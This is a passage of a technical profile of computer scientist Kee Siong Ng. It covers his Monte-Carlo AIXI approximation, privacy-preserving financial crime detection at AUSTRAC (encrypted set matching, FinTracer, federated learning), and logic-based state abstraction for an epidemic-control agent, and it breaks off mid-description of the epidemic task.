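# Kee Siong Ng: from approximating AIXI to pricing the harm AI agents cause

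## 2005 to 2012: the first working approximation of AIXI

Kee Siong Ng is a computer scientist at the Australian National University (ANU) who works on general-purpose learning agents, reasoning with logic and probability, and privacy technology. He wrote his ANU doctoral thesis, *Learning Comprehensible Theories from Structured Data* (2005), under John Lloyd, with whom he worked on machine learning in higher-order logic. In 2010 he held a post at Medicare Australia, which ran the country's public health insurance, while also affiliated with ANU. He later worked with AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency. ANU's staff page, *Kee Siong Ng*, now lists him as an associate professor in its Software Innovation Institute and, since 2018, a Translational Fellow. It also lists three cheques for $2.56 from Donald Knuth, who pays that sum to readers who find errors in his books.

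In 2010 Ng and his co-authors built a working program that approximates AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that no computer can run. Marcus Hutter, also at ANU and one of the co-authors, devised AIXI. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) described the program briefly. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gave the full account in December, and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) published it in January 2011.

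The full paper, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, lists Joel Veness, Ng, Hutter, William Uther and David Silver as authors but does not specify who contributed what, so it is not enough to credit Ng with a particular algorithm or proof. The Chessprogramming wiki, a minor source, hints at his role by naming him first among the five supervisors of Veness's 2011 doctoral thesis. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* received an honourable mention for the 2014 IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper prize, and the committee called it "the first plausible realization of an AIXI agent". Ng's staff page mentions the award without naming the paper, but JAIR's prize list identifies it.

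### The ideal agent

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation and a number, the reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. The agent does not initially know how the environment works, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible over a fixed number of future cycles, called the horizon.

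One of the paper's test problems, Tiger, shows why the agent needs the history and not just the latest observation. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the gold door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives a report of the tiger's position that is right 85% of the time. An agent that opens a door straight away loses 45 points on average. If it listens once and trusts the report, opening a door loses 6.5 points on average. After two reports that agree, the door they favor has the gold about 97% of the time, and opening it gains about 6.7 points on average.

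Write $e_k$ for the environment's answer in cycle *k*, meaning the observation together with the reward $r_k$. At time *t*, with the actions and answers of all earlier cycles on record, AIXI picks

$$\text{action}_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \; \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \; \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{e_{t+m}} \Big[ \sum_{k=t}^{t+m} r_k \Big] \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. The last sum is over the set *Q* of all programs that, given the actions from the first cycle to cycle *t* + *m*, print exactly the answers $e_1$ to $e_{t+m}$. Each such program is one hypothesis about the environment, and *Q* excludes any program that contradicts the history. A program's weight, $2^{-\ell(q)}$, halves with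 every extra bit, so a program ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight.

The expression in square brackets is the total reward along one possible future. To its left, sums alternate with maxima. Each sum averages over the environment's possible responses, and each maximum picks the agent's best action given the responses before it. This alternation is called expectimax. The outermost "arg max" returns the first action of the best plan, and *m* is how far ahead the agent looks.

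Hutter's theory guarantees that if the true environment is computable, the expected squared error of the agent's mixture predictions, summed over an unlimited lifetime, is at most $K \ln 2$, where *K* is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description. If that description is 1,000 bits long, the expected total is at most about 693.

Nobody can evaluate the equation, though, because its last sum has infinitely many terms and no procedure can decide in general whether a given program will ever print the required output (Turing's halting problem). The planning half is computable given a model of the environment, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of cycles planned ahead. The paper's version of tic-tac-toe has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations. Planning one cycle ahead means considering about 177,000 branches, and two cycles means over 31 billion, before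 counting the different rewards.

Veness and colleagues therefore treated AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour to aim at, and replaced each half with something a workstation could run. They called the result the first computationally feasible approximation. Their paper cites earlier attempts, including Sergey Pankov's 2008 proposal to sample programs at random, so that description needs a small qualification. The stronger part of the claim is that the new agent scaled to problems of some size.

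### A mixture of trees in place of all programs

AIXI's last sum is an extreme case of a Bayesian mixture. In general, a mixture starts from a class of candidate environments, gives each candidate $\rho$ a starting weight, and predicts with the weighted average

$$\xi(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\rho} w_\rho\, \rho(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

where each *x* is an observation together with its reward. After every cycle, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate assigned to what actually happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Good predictors gain weight. The authors kept this machinery and shrank the class of candidates. The obstacle is that updating the weights one at a time takes as many steps as there are candidates, and a general agent needs an enormous number of them.

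Context Tree Weighting (CTW) gets around this for one class, prediction suffix trees. Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published CTW in 1995 as a data compression method. A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit of a binary sequence from the last few bits. One reads the sequence backwards from the most recent bit, taking the left branch for a 1 and the right branch for a 0, until one reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. In the paper's example, the string 1110 leads right for the final 0, then left for the 1 before it, to a leaf with probability 0.3.

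The leaf probabilities have to come from data. CTW uses the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator, which depends only on how many zeros (*a*) and ones (*b*) have turned up in that context:

$$\Pr(\text{next bit} = 1) = \frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

With no data, this gives one half. It amounts to starting with half an imaginary zero and half an imaginary one, and it never assigns zero probability to anything.

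That leaves the shape of the tree, and there are a great many shapes. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, counted 2 trees of depth at most 1, then 26 at depth 3 and 458,330 at depth 5. The experiments used depths of up to 96. CTW averages over all of them with a single data structure, a full binary tree with a KT estimator at every node. Write $KT_n$ for the probability that the estimator at node *n* gives to the bits seen in that node's context. The weighted probability of the node is then

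$$P_w^n = \begin{cases} KT_n & \text{at the maximum depth} \\ \tfrac{1}{2} KT_n + \tfrac{1}{2} P_w^{n0} P_w^{n1} & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

where *n0* and *n1* are the node's two children. The first term covers the case in which this much context is enough, and the second the case in which one more bit helps. Each child's value is itself a sum over subtrees, so multiplying the two children together produces every pairing of a left subtree with a right one. By the time the calculation reaches the root, it has summed over every tree. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from root to leaf, so an update takes a number of steps proportional to the depth.

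In the smallest case, with a maximum depth of 1, there are two trees. One uses no context and the other uses the previous symbol. Each starts with weight 1/2. Suppose the sequence 0101 follows a 1. The table gives the probability that each model assigns to each symbol as it arrives.

| Symbol | Previous symbol | Model without context | Model using previous symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
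| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Whole sequence | | 3/128 | 9/64 |

The mixture gives the sequence probability ½ × 3/128 + ½ × 9/64 = 21/256. The second model, which captures the alternation, contributes 18/256 of this, so its weight rises from 1/2 to 6/7 after four symbols. For the fifth symbol, the first model gives 0 a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 5/6, so the mixture gives it the weighted average, 11/14.

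CTW's inventors designed it for sequences that come from outside, but an agent's own actions are part of its history. The authors therefore included action bits in the context without updating any estimator on them, so the model conditions on actions but does not predict them. They also gave each bit of the observation and reward its own tree, which makes 24 trees in the Pac-Man test. Separate trees preserve the distinction between bits with different meanings, which a single tree may lose because its input is just a stream of zeros and ones.

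The substitution in AIXI's equation is then quite compact. If one writes AIXI's mixture as a sum over environments weighted by their complexity *K*, the change is

$$\sum_{\rho} 2^{-K(\rho)} \rho(x \mid a) \quad \longrightarrow \quad \sum_{M} 2^{-\Gamma(M)} \Pr(x \mid M, a)$$

where *M* ranges over the trees (one for each bit) and $\Gamma(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write down their shape. Both sides penalise complexity. The right-hand side gives up almost all of AIXI's generality and becomes computable in exchange. Ng's own later verdict was measured: in *Approximating Solomonoff Induction*, a post on his blog, he counted this use of CTW among the "reasonably effective" approximations of AIXI's predictive half.

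### Simulated futures in place of exhaustive planning

For the other half, the authors adapted UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that had done well in computer Go. The search samples possible futures, mostly the promising ones, instead of examining them all. The new version, ρUCT, works with histories rather than the known states UCT uses, and it accepts any model of the environment, including a mixture.

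Each simulation starts from the present history and moves down a tree of futures that earlier simulations have built. Where it is the agent's turn, the search tries any action it has not yet tried. Once it has tried them all, it takes the action *a* with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward that followed action *a* after history *h* in past simulations, *T* counts visits, and *α* and *β* are the lowest and highest possible rewards. The first term favours actions that have led to high rewards, the second favours actions tried less often, and the constant *C* sets the balance. On the environment's turn, the search samples an observation and reward from the CTW mixture. When it reaches a history not yet in the tree, it adds a node, plays random actions up to the horizon, and updates the averages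 along the path it took. With unlimited simulations, the estimates converge to the exact expectimax values for the model in use.

During the search, the program updates the mixture with the simulated history, so predictions deep in a simulated future reflect what the agent would have learnt by then. In principle, this lets the planner correctly value an action whose only benefit is information, such as listening for the tiger. Afterwards, the program reverses the updates to restore the trees to their state before the simulation.

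### What the tests found

The authors named the combined agent MC-AIXI and tested it on nine small problems: two mazes, a 4 × 4 grid in which every observation is identical, Tiger, an extended Tiger, tic-tac-toe against a random player, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with an exploitable habit, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) against an opponent playing a Nash strategy, and a version of Pac-Man with restricted vision. The agent was not given the rules. It first gathered experience under a policy that mixed in many random actions. The authors then switched exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles.

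The table lists the resources MC-AIXI needed for near-optimal play and its scores. The last column gives the score when a simpler planner, which only compares first actions, replaced the tree search. Both planners used the same learnt model and number of simulations.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Reward per cycle, tree search | Reward per cycle, simple planner |
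|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

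The poker score matches the best possible result against that opponent, 1/18 of a chip per round. The last two columns are nearly the same almost everywhere. Tree search was indispensable only in extended Tiger, where the agent must listen while seated and then stand up before it can open a door. The authors attribute this to their "modest set of test domains", in which an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. So the results are better evidence for the CTW half of the design than for the search half.

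MC-AIXI was tested against two other algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree, from 1996, groups histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test finds that its histories lead to different rewards. Active-LZ bases its predictions on Lempel-Ziv compression. MC-AIXI matched or beat both on every problem used to compare them. Active-LZ learnt much more slowly, and could not run tic-tac-toe in reasonable time because it lists every possible observation on each cycle. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its tests for splitting states made long runs too slow.

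The comparison is a fair attempt, though Veness and colleagues ran both their own agent and its competitors. No public U-Tree code existed, so they wrote their own and chose many of its settings, tuning exploration and learning rates for each problem. They first checked that their version of Active-LZ reproduced its published results. In the short version of the paper, they had compared an earlier form of their agent with those published results on rock-paper-scissors. Their agent played optimally within a million cycles, while Active-LZ was still short of the optimum after 100 million.

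Pac-Man was the hard case, with about 10<sup>60</sup> underlying states. The agent has no map, but it sees which neighbouring cells are walls, whether a ghost or food is in direct line of sight, whether food is within smelling distance, and whether a power pill is active. It loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught, and gains 10 for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. Its average reward rose with experience, up to 250,000 cycles, and with the number of simulations per decision, from 500 to 5,000. The authors watched it play and reported that it avoided walls, found food and fled from ghosts, but had not learnt to chase ghosts after eating a power pill and sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. They had no optimal score for comparison and gave no other agent's score, so the results show that more computation helped but not how good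 the agent was.

### What the approximation gives up

The authors acknowledged the agent's main weakness, which is that it will do badly wherever a suffix tree of limited depth predicts badly. Such a tree cannot represent dependence on anything before its window of recent bits, or a running count such as whether the number of ones so far is odd. One cycle of Pac-Man takes 26 bits (2 for the action, 16 for the observation, 8 for the reward), so a depth of 96 bits covers fewer than four cycles, and a ghost last seen five moves ago does not affect the prediction. Even where a large tree would model the environment well, learning it may take a prohibitive amount of experience. The authors thought it "unrealistic" to expect their agent to cope with real images or audio.

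Exploration is the other weakness they admitted. AIXI explores exactly when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring. MC-AIXI can weigh this tradeoff only if the benefit arrives within its planning horizon, which was four cycles in Pac-Man, so the authors added random actions. At the start of the Pac-Man run nearly every action was random, and after 250,000 cycles about 8% still were.

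The authors proved that the agent's estimates of future reward converge to the true values if the environment follows fixed rules that depend only on a bounded stretch of recent history. To argue that the agent's behaviour approaches the optimum, they also assumed that no mistake is permanent. They conceded that this argument "isn't completely rigorous", because the proof covers a countable class of models and KT estimators produce an uncountable one.

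Ng, Veness and Hutter, with Michael Bowling of the University of Alberta, soon improved the predictor in *Context Tree Switching*. A weighted mixture guarantees performance close to that of the best single model, but this is less useful if the best model changes as data accumulate. The new method therefore replaced the fixed half-and-half weighting at each node with a scheme that averages over sequences of models. Following a sequence with *s* switches among *N* models over *n* symbols adds at most $(s+1)(\log_2 N + \log_2 n)$ bits of code length, or about 84 bits for two models, three switches and a million symbols. The method looks at the same window of recent bits as CTW, and its running time and memory grow at the same rate. It compressed the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of test files, consistently better than CTW did.

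*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* suggests a way past the window as future work. Each node of a context tree can test any yes-or-no property of the whole history, instead of the value of one recent bit, and the CTW recursion still works. For trees built from richer logical tests, the paper cites several earlier works, including Ng's 2005 thesis.

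## 2015 to 2026: finding financial crime without pooling private data

From about 2016, Ng worked at AUSTRAC on how to find money laundering when the evidence is scattered across banks and agencies that may not share customer data. AUSTRAC receives reports of large cash transactions, international transfers and anything a bank finds suspicious, but not of ordinary domestic transfers. A bank sees only the payments into and out of its own accounts, and in most circumstances it commits a crime if it reveals that it has reported a customer. Criminals exploit these gaps by moving money through several banks, a form of what investigators call layering.

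In *Australia unveils world-first "privacy preserving" fintel encryption project*, Lynch (2020) reported that tracing financial crime was slow because AUSTRAC had to send a formal request for information each time a trail reached a new institution. Maria Milosavljevic, then the agency's chief innovation officer, wanted to analyse the data without bringing it together, and recruited Ng from Singapore to work on this.

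Around 2018 Ng and Tania Churchill assembled a team of researchers and engineers from AUSTRAC and ANU. The money came from Ng's ANU fellowship, a data analysis programme led by the national science agency's Data61 laboratory, and a federal budget measure to expand the Fintel Alliance, a partnership of banks, police and government agencies that AUSTRAC founded in 2017. Lynch put the federal grant at A$28.4 million. In 2023 Ng divided the team's task into three computational problems, in order of difficulty: finding the suspects that two agencies have in common, finding a pattern of transfers that crosses banks, and training a model on data held by several banks.

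### Matching two lists

Private set intersection lets two agencies learn which suspects appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. Li, Ranbaduge and Ng (2024), in *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence*, explain a version published in 2004 that relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows some calculations on data without decrypting it. In an additive scheme, combining two encrypted numbers produces an encryption of their sum:

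$$\text{Dec}\big(\text{Enc}(m_1) \circ \text{Enc}(m_2)\big) = m_1 + m_2$$

Anyone with the public key can encrypt, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt.

Suppose one agency's suspects have the identification numbers 3 and 7. The agency forms the polynomial $f(x) = (x-3)(x-7) = x^2 - 10x + 21$, which is zero only at those two numbers. It encrypts the coefficients and sends them to the other agency. For each number *d* on its own list, the second agency picks a random *r* and sends back an encryption of $r f(d) + d$. If *d* is 7, the polynomial is zero, so the first agency decrypts the answer and gets 7, which is a match. If *d* is 8 and *r* is 4, the answer is 4 × 5 + 8 = 28, which matches nothing and conceals the 8. Real systems use far larger numbers, so accidental matches are very unlikely.

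An intelligence agency can use the same method to ask banks which of its suspects are customers. Sending a bank the list openly might lead it to tip off a suspect or close the suspect's account before investigators have finished, and would also name suspects who have never dealt with that bank. Ng regarded this first problem as solved. Financial intelligence units in the European Union have matched suspects through the FIU.net system for over a decade.

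### What encryption leaves exposed

The protocol hides everything except the answer, but enough answers can reveal a whole database. If identification numbers have eight digits, a hundred queries of a million numbers each cover every possibility, and the matches reproduce the other party's list without anyone breaking the encryption. In a 2025 blog post, *Data Security vs Cyber Security*, Ng made the general point that cyber security mainly controls who has access to data, while data security also has to control what people can infer from the data they are given.

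Differential privacy limits that inference. A randomised procedure *A* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in at most one record, and any set *O* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D') \in O]$$

With ε = 0.1, one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. The usual method is to add random noise to the answer, which makes it less accurate. The guarantee also weakens as queries are repeated, and ten such queries together allow a factor of about 2.7.

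An exact list of shared suspects cannot satisfy differential privacy, because a name appears on it only if that person is in the database. Michael Purcell, Yang Li and Ng instead designed a protocol, *Split, Count, and Share* (2023), that gives a noisy estimate of how many entries two lists have in common. Ng's group later used differential privacy in learning to control populations, for example during an epidemic, and in charging AI agents for the harm they cause.

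### Following money across banks

The team used FinTracer for the second problem. Michael Brand, Ng's colleague at AUSTRAC, developed the algorithm, and Ng did not co-write the paper that describes it. Ng helped assemble the team and later explained and promoted the method.

*FinTracer* (2023), by Brand, Ivey-Law and Churchill, uses fraud against Australia's disability insurance scheme as its example. A criminal receives scheme money at one bank, passes it through other accounts and sends it overseas from another bank. An analyst at AUSTRAC specifies the source accounts (those receiving scheme payments), the destination accounts (those sending large sums abroad), the kind of transfer to follow and the maximum number of steps. FinTracer returns every destination account that money from a source account could have reached within that many steps.

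This is a breadth-first search of a network, which matrix multiplication can carry out. Let *M* have a 1 in row *j*, column *i* if account *i* has paid account *j*, and let the vector *t* have a 1 for each source account. Then *Mt* marks the accounts one step away, and multiplying by *M* again marks those two steps away. Since *M* contains only zeros and ones, the multiplication needs only addition, which additive encryption allows. Each bank uses only the transfers it can already see, so no one holds the whole matrix.

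Take account A at North Bank and accounts B and C at South Bank. A receives scheme money and pays B, B pays C, and C sends the money abroad. North Bank knows where the money came from but loses sight of it at B. South Bank sees every transfer but does not know that A's money came from the scheme. With the accounts in the order A, B, C,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad t = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad Mt = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad M^2t = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

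The banks carry out this calculation on encrypted values as follows.

1. AUSTRAC creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and sends both banks the public key and the query. North Bank finds that A received scheme money and gives it an encrypted 1.
2. North Bank adds a fresh encryption of zero to A's value, which changes its appearance but not the number inside, and sends it to South Bank. South Bank records it as B's value without being able to tell whether it is a 1 or a 0.
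3. South Bank passes B's value on to C. If several payments had reached C, it would have added their encrypted values. Each bank also keeps an encrypted running total for every account.
4. South Bank picks out C, which sent money abroad, and multiplies its total by a random non-zero number. A zero would remain zero, while anything else becomes random, so AUSTRAC cannot count the routes the money took. The bank mixes in fake entries that encrypt zero, shuffles everything and sends it without account numbers.
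5. AUSTRAC decrypts the entries and tells South Bank which position is non-zero. South Bank looks it up and names C.

AUSTRAC learns about C but not B, and North Bank learns nothing about what happened after B. The fake entries provide differential privacy by hiding exactly how many of a bank's accounts fit the description of a destination. They are all zeros, so they cannot cause a false match. Because a bank can add fake entries but not remove real ones, the method provides only a weaker form of differential privacy, which may fail with a small probability δ.

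Brand and colleagues timed FinTracer on four cloud machines, each using one processor core and one graphics chip, to represent Australia's four major banks. The largest test used a random network the size of Australia's monthly transaction network, with about 134 million accounts and 268 million links. The table gives average times with a million source accounts per bank.

| Links visible to one bank | First step (seconds) | Each later step (seconds) | Reading 100 results (seconds) |
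|---|---|---|---|
| 10,775 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 907,565 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 0.11 |
| 9,586,273 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 0.11 |
| 87,288,800 | 552.6 | 601.6 | 0.11 |

At full scale, a two-step search like the one above would take about 19 minutes. Each step moved 32 gigabytes between the banks, which the authors said they could cut to a quarter. These are good figures for encrypted computation at national scale. The evidence that FinTracer catches criminals is weaker, because the authors ran it on real transactions to check that it could detect crimes but published no detection or false-alarm rates.

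The privacy guarantee assumes that AUSTRAC does not collude with a bank to learn about other banks' customers, and the protocol does not stop a bank from reporting false information. The authors accepted both risks because AUSTRAC is a government agency that regulates the banks. In the survey, Ng, Li and their colleagues write that FinTracer avoids disclosing suspects' identities to banks. This slightly overstates the privacy of the published version, in which the banks receive the search criteria and each learns which of its own accounts matched.

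### Training a model on data that stay put

Federated learning addresses the third problem by training one model while each bank keeps its own data. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a linear model that predicts a person's risk score. Each bank calculates its part of the score from the features it holds and encrypts it, and the banks add up the parts. The intelligence agency decrypts only the total $\hat y_l$ for each person *l*, compares it with the known score $y_l$ and returns the difference. The bank holding feature *j* then adjusts that feature's weight,

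$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \frac{\alpha}{m} \sum_{l=1}^{m} (\hat y_l - y_l)\, x_{l,j}$$

where *m* is the number of people and *α* sets the size of the adjustment. The bank needs only the differences and its own data, $x_{l,j}$. Repeating the cycle trains the model. The survey also warns that in federated learning generally, the updates that parties exchange can sometimes leak information about individuals.

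All this works only if the banks know which of their records belong to the same person, and the programme stalled on that problem. Banks record names and addresses inconsistently, so the matching has to be probabilistic. Ng and Hamish Ivey-Law used an existing method called P-Sig, which looks for combinations of details likely to identify one person, and ran it on encrypted data. AUSTRAC needed to match two datasets of at least 20 million records each. In 2023 Ng conceded that their method was arguably too complex and needed too much computation for that, and said they were still thinking about the problem. The later survey gives a slightly more positive assessment, describing encrypted matching as "somewhat scalable". It also identifies a second obstacle, which is that there are few confirmed cases of financial crime to train models on, and models that simply look for anomalies raise too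 many false alarms.

Banks may be reluctant to contribute good data if everyone receives the same model. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (2020), by Lingjuan Lyu, Ng and colleagues, proposed giving each participant a model whose quality reflects the participant's contribution. *Factored Conditional Filtering* (2022), by Dawei Chen, Ng and colleagues, described how to track a large network from partial observations by splitting it into small parts. Ng suggested using this method to monitor the health of the financial system.

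### The case for using these tools now

An expanded version of the survey later appeared in the Journal of Economic Criminology. In it, Li and colleagues argue that detection fails mainly because no single institution's data includes the links between institutions. Changing the law to allow more sharing is slow and uncertain, but they say privacy technology lets willing institutions match and analyse encrypted records under existing law and decrypt only the few that look suspicious. They want agencies to adopt it alongside legal reform, not as a substitute, and to use the experience to inform that reform. They add that transaction data alone cannot prove a crime, so investigators still have to connect the money to an offence such as drug trafficking or tax evasion.

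The survey supports this with twelve projects from around the world. In one, the bank BNY Mellon reported 20% fewer false positives and 20% more true positives. In another, an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements found up to three times as much complex money laundering, with up to 80% fewer false positives. Both sets of figures come from organisations involved in the projects. Some of the other cases support the argument less strongly because they involve a good deal of ordinary data sharing. For instance, five Dutch banks uploaded transactions to a central store they trusted.

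The claim that institutions can adopt these tools swiftly is hard to reconcile with AUSTRAC's experience. Four years after Ng arrived, Lynch reported that its encrypted tracing project was still in a "discovery" phase. The only test of the project that the survey records used a simulated network of banks, with a sample of real data. But AUSTRAC has released FinTracer's code for anyone to use.

### What the Fintel Alliance runs

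By 2026 the alliance had a working system for joint analysis, the Collaborative Analytics Hub, but it appears to pool the data. According to AUSTRAC's *2024–25 Fintel Alliance Annual Report Extract* (2025), banks supplied records of cash deposits under legal notice for the hub's first project. AUSTRAC combined the records and built interactive dashboards with the banks' data scientists. The alliance found previously unseen criminal networks, and in 2024–25 it made the hub a core function. In 2026 it announced the results of Operation Claw, a joint analysis of data from ten major banks. AUSTRAC said in *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders* that the suspected fraudulent loans could total hundreds of millions of dollars.

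There is no public evidence that the hub uses FinTracer or any of the programme's other encrypted methods. AUSTRAC does not mention them in its annual report extract or in *Collaborative Analytics Hub*, its 2026 tender for a successor. In the tender, AUSTRAC describes the present hub as "limited in scale, automation, and architectural maturity" and asks for a design that integrates public and private data on a single platform, without specifying whether the data would stay encrypted during analysis. AUSTRAC declined to comment when iTnews asked about the hub's technology for *Fintel Alliance starts planning its next-gen analytics hub*.

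The law has also changed since the team designed FinTracer. AUSTRAC's *CEO end year update* (2025) lists reforms to the tipping-off offence and new information-gathering powers as already in force. Some of the remaining reluctance to share may have little to do with the law. After a summit in October 2026, the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime concluded in *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) that financial institutions hold back intelligence even though the law often lets them share more than they assume.

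## 2022 to 2026: adding logic and human knowledge to AIXI-style agents

In 2022 Ng returned to AIXI with two of his doctoral students, Samuel Yang-Zhao and Tianyu Wang. They wanted to fix the main weakness of the 2010 agent, that it predicts from a fixed window of recent bits. In their main test problem, the agent must control an epidemic among 1,133 people, and at each step it sees a test result for every person (positive, negative or unknown). At two bits per result, one observation takes 2,266 bits. A 96-bit window, the longest in the 2010 experiments, would cover only 48 people at the latest step.

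The new agent predicts from features of the whole history instead, such as the share of people who tested positive. A function that reduces a history to a few such features is called a state abstraction. The three authors wrote these features in a logic that Ng and John Lloyd had worked with since Ng's doctorate.

### Building features in higher-order logic

In higher-order logic, a function can take other functions as inputs and return functions as outputs. Ng's doctoral work used this to learn rules about structured objects. In one example, a train was a list of carriages, each with a shape, a length and a load, and a candidate rule might test whether any carriage was short. A set of rewriting rules, much like a grammar, generated the candidates from simpler parts.

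The same method can express "more than a tenth of this person's contacts tested positive". It takes three functions:

- *positive* takes a history and returns a second function, which is true of each person whose latest test was positive.
- *share* takes a function of that kind and returns the proportion of a chosen group for which it is true.
- *(> 0.1)* takes a number and returns true or false.

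For a person *p*, the feature is

$$\text{positive} \circ \text{share}_{\text{contacts}(p)} \circ (> 0.1)$$

where ∘ passes the result of each function to the one on its right. If 2 of 12 contacts tested positive, the share is 0.17 and the feature is true. If only 1 did, the share is 0.08 and it is false. Because *share* accepts any true-or-false function, replacing *positive* with *quarantined* gives another feature with no extra work.

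The same logic can express probabilities. In *Probabilistic modelling, inference and learning using logical theories*, Ng, Lloyd and Uther (2009) represented an uncertain value by a function that gives each possibility a probability. In one example, a user asks a television recommendation program about a show "during dinner time", which means the 7:30 sitcom with probability 0.8 and the 8:30 drama with probability 0.2. The user likes sitcoms with probability 0.9 and dramas with probability 0.2. Composing the functions gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, the probability that the user will like the intended show. Ng and colleagues accepted that a specialised system might do better than their general one on any single application.

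The programming language for all this was Bach, an extension of Haskell that Lloyd and Ng built in *Declarative Programming for Agent Applications* (2011). Bach can also express what an agent believes, what it thinks other agents believe, and what was true at earlier times.

### From 1,489 features to about 30

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, started by generating a long list of yes-or-no features, 1,489 of them for the epidemic. Of these, 1,326 described the agent's own recent actions, and the rest covered infection rates, changes in those rates and recent rewards. A choice of features defines a state abstraction *φ*, and the state is the list of answers for the chosen features.

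A good abstraction should predict rewards without being too complicated. The authors therefore looked for the *φ* that minimises

$$\text{Cost}(\phi) = \text{CL}(r_{1:n} \mid s_{1:n}, a_{1:n}) + \text{CL}(\phi)$$

where *r*, *s* and *a* are the rewards, states and actions so far, and CL is the code length, the number of bits needed to write something down. Good predictions shorten the code. A reward that the model gave a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and one it gave 0.9 costs about 0.15. Hutter's earlier version of this criterion also counted the bits needed to encode the states. Yang-Zhao and his co-authors dropped that term because it contains no information about reward. An abstraction that puts every history into a single state would score perfectly on it and be useless.

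The 1,489 features have about 10<sup>448</sup> subsets, too many for any computer to compare. Instead, for each possible reward, the program marks the combinations of state and action in which that reward is unusually likely. It then represents the marks as a binary decision diagram, a tree of yes-or-no tests, and deletes any test whose two branches lead to the same result. For example, if a combination is marked exactly when features 1 and 3 are true, the final diagram doesn't test feature 2.

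The order of the tests affects which features survive, so the program repeats the procedure on 500 random sets of eight features and keeps the features that survive often enough. The selection is noisy because each feature appears in fewer than three sets on average. The authors found that the program kept some apparently random features about past actions. In a blog post about the paper, Ng called feature selection "highly non-trivial" and said they were solving it heuristically.

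The last two stages adapt the 2010 design. Context Tree Weighting now runs on the chosen features and predicts each bit of the next state and reward from the previous state and action. The reward predictions converge quickly if the supplied features are enough to model the environment. The agent then plans by Monte Carlo tree search. Abstract states recur, unlike full histories, so the search can keep its estimates from one decision to the next and needs fewer simulations.

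### Controlling an epidemic

The contact network came from email data and had 5,451 links. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and recovered people can become susceptible again. A susceptible person with *k* infectious contacts becomes exposed with probability

$$\frac{1-(1-\beta)^k}{\omega}$$

where *β* is the transmission rate and *ω* is the person's immunity, which starts at 1. If *β* were 0.1, three infectious contacts would give an unvaccinated person a 27% chance of infection, and an immunity of 2 would halve it.

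The agent has 11 actions. It can do nothing, vaccinate one fifth of the population, or quarantine the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% for one step. The ranking puts first the people who most often lie on the shortest paths between others. At each step the reward is

$$r = -\lambda \times (\text{positive tests}) - (\text{cost of the action})$$

The agent loses 1 point for each person quarantined and 0.5 for each person vaccinated. When *λ* = 10, the reward is about −727 if there are 50 positive tests and a fifth of the population is in quarantine. Ending the epidemic earns the agent 2 points per person, or 2,266 in total.

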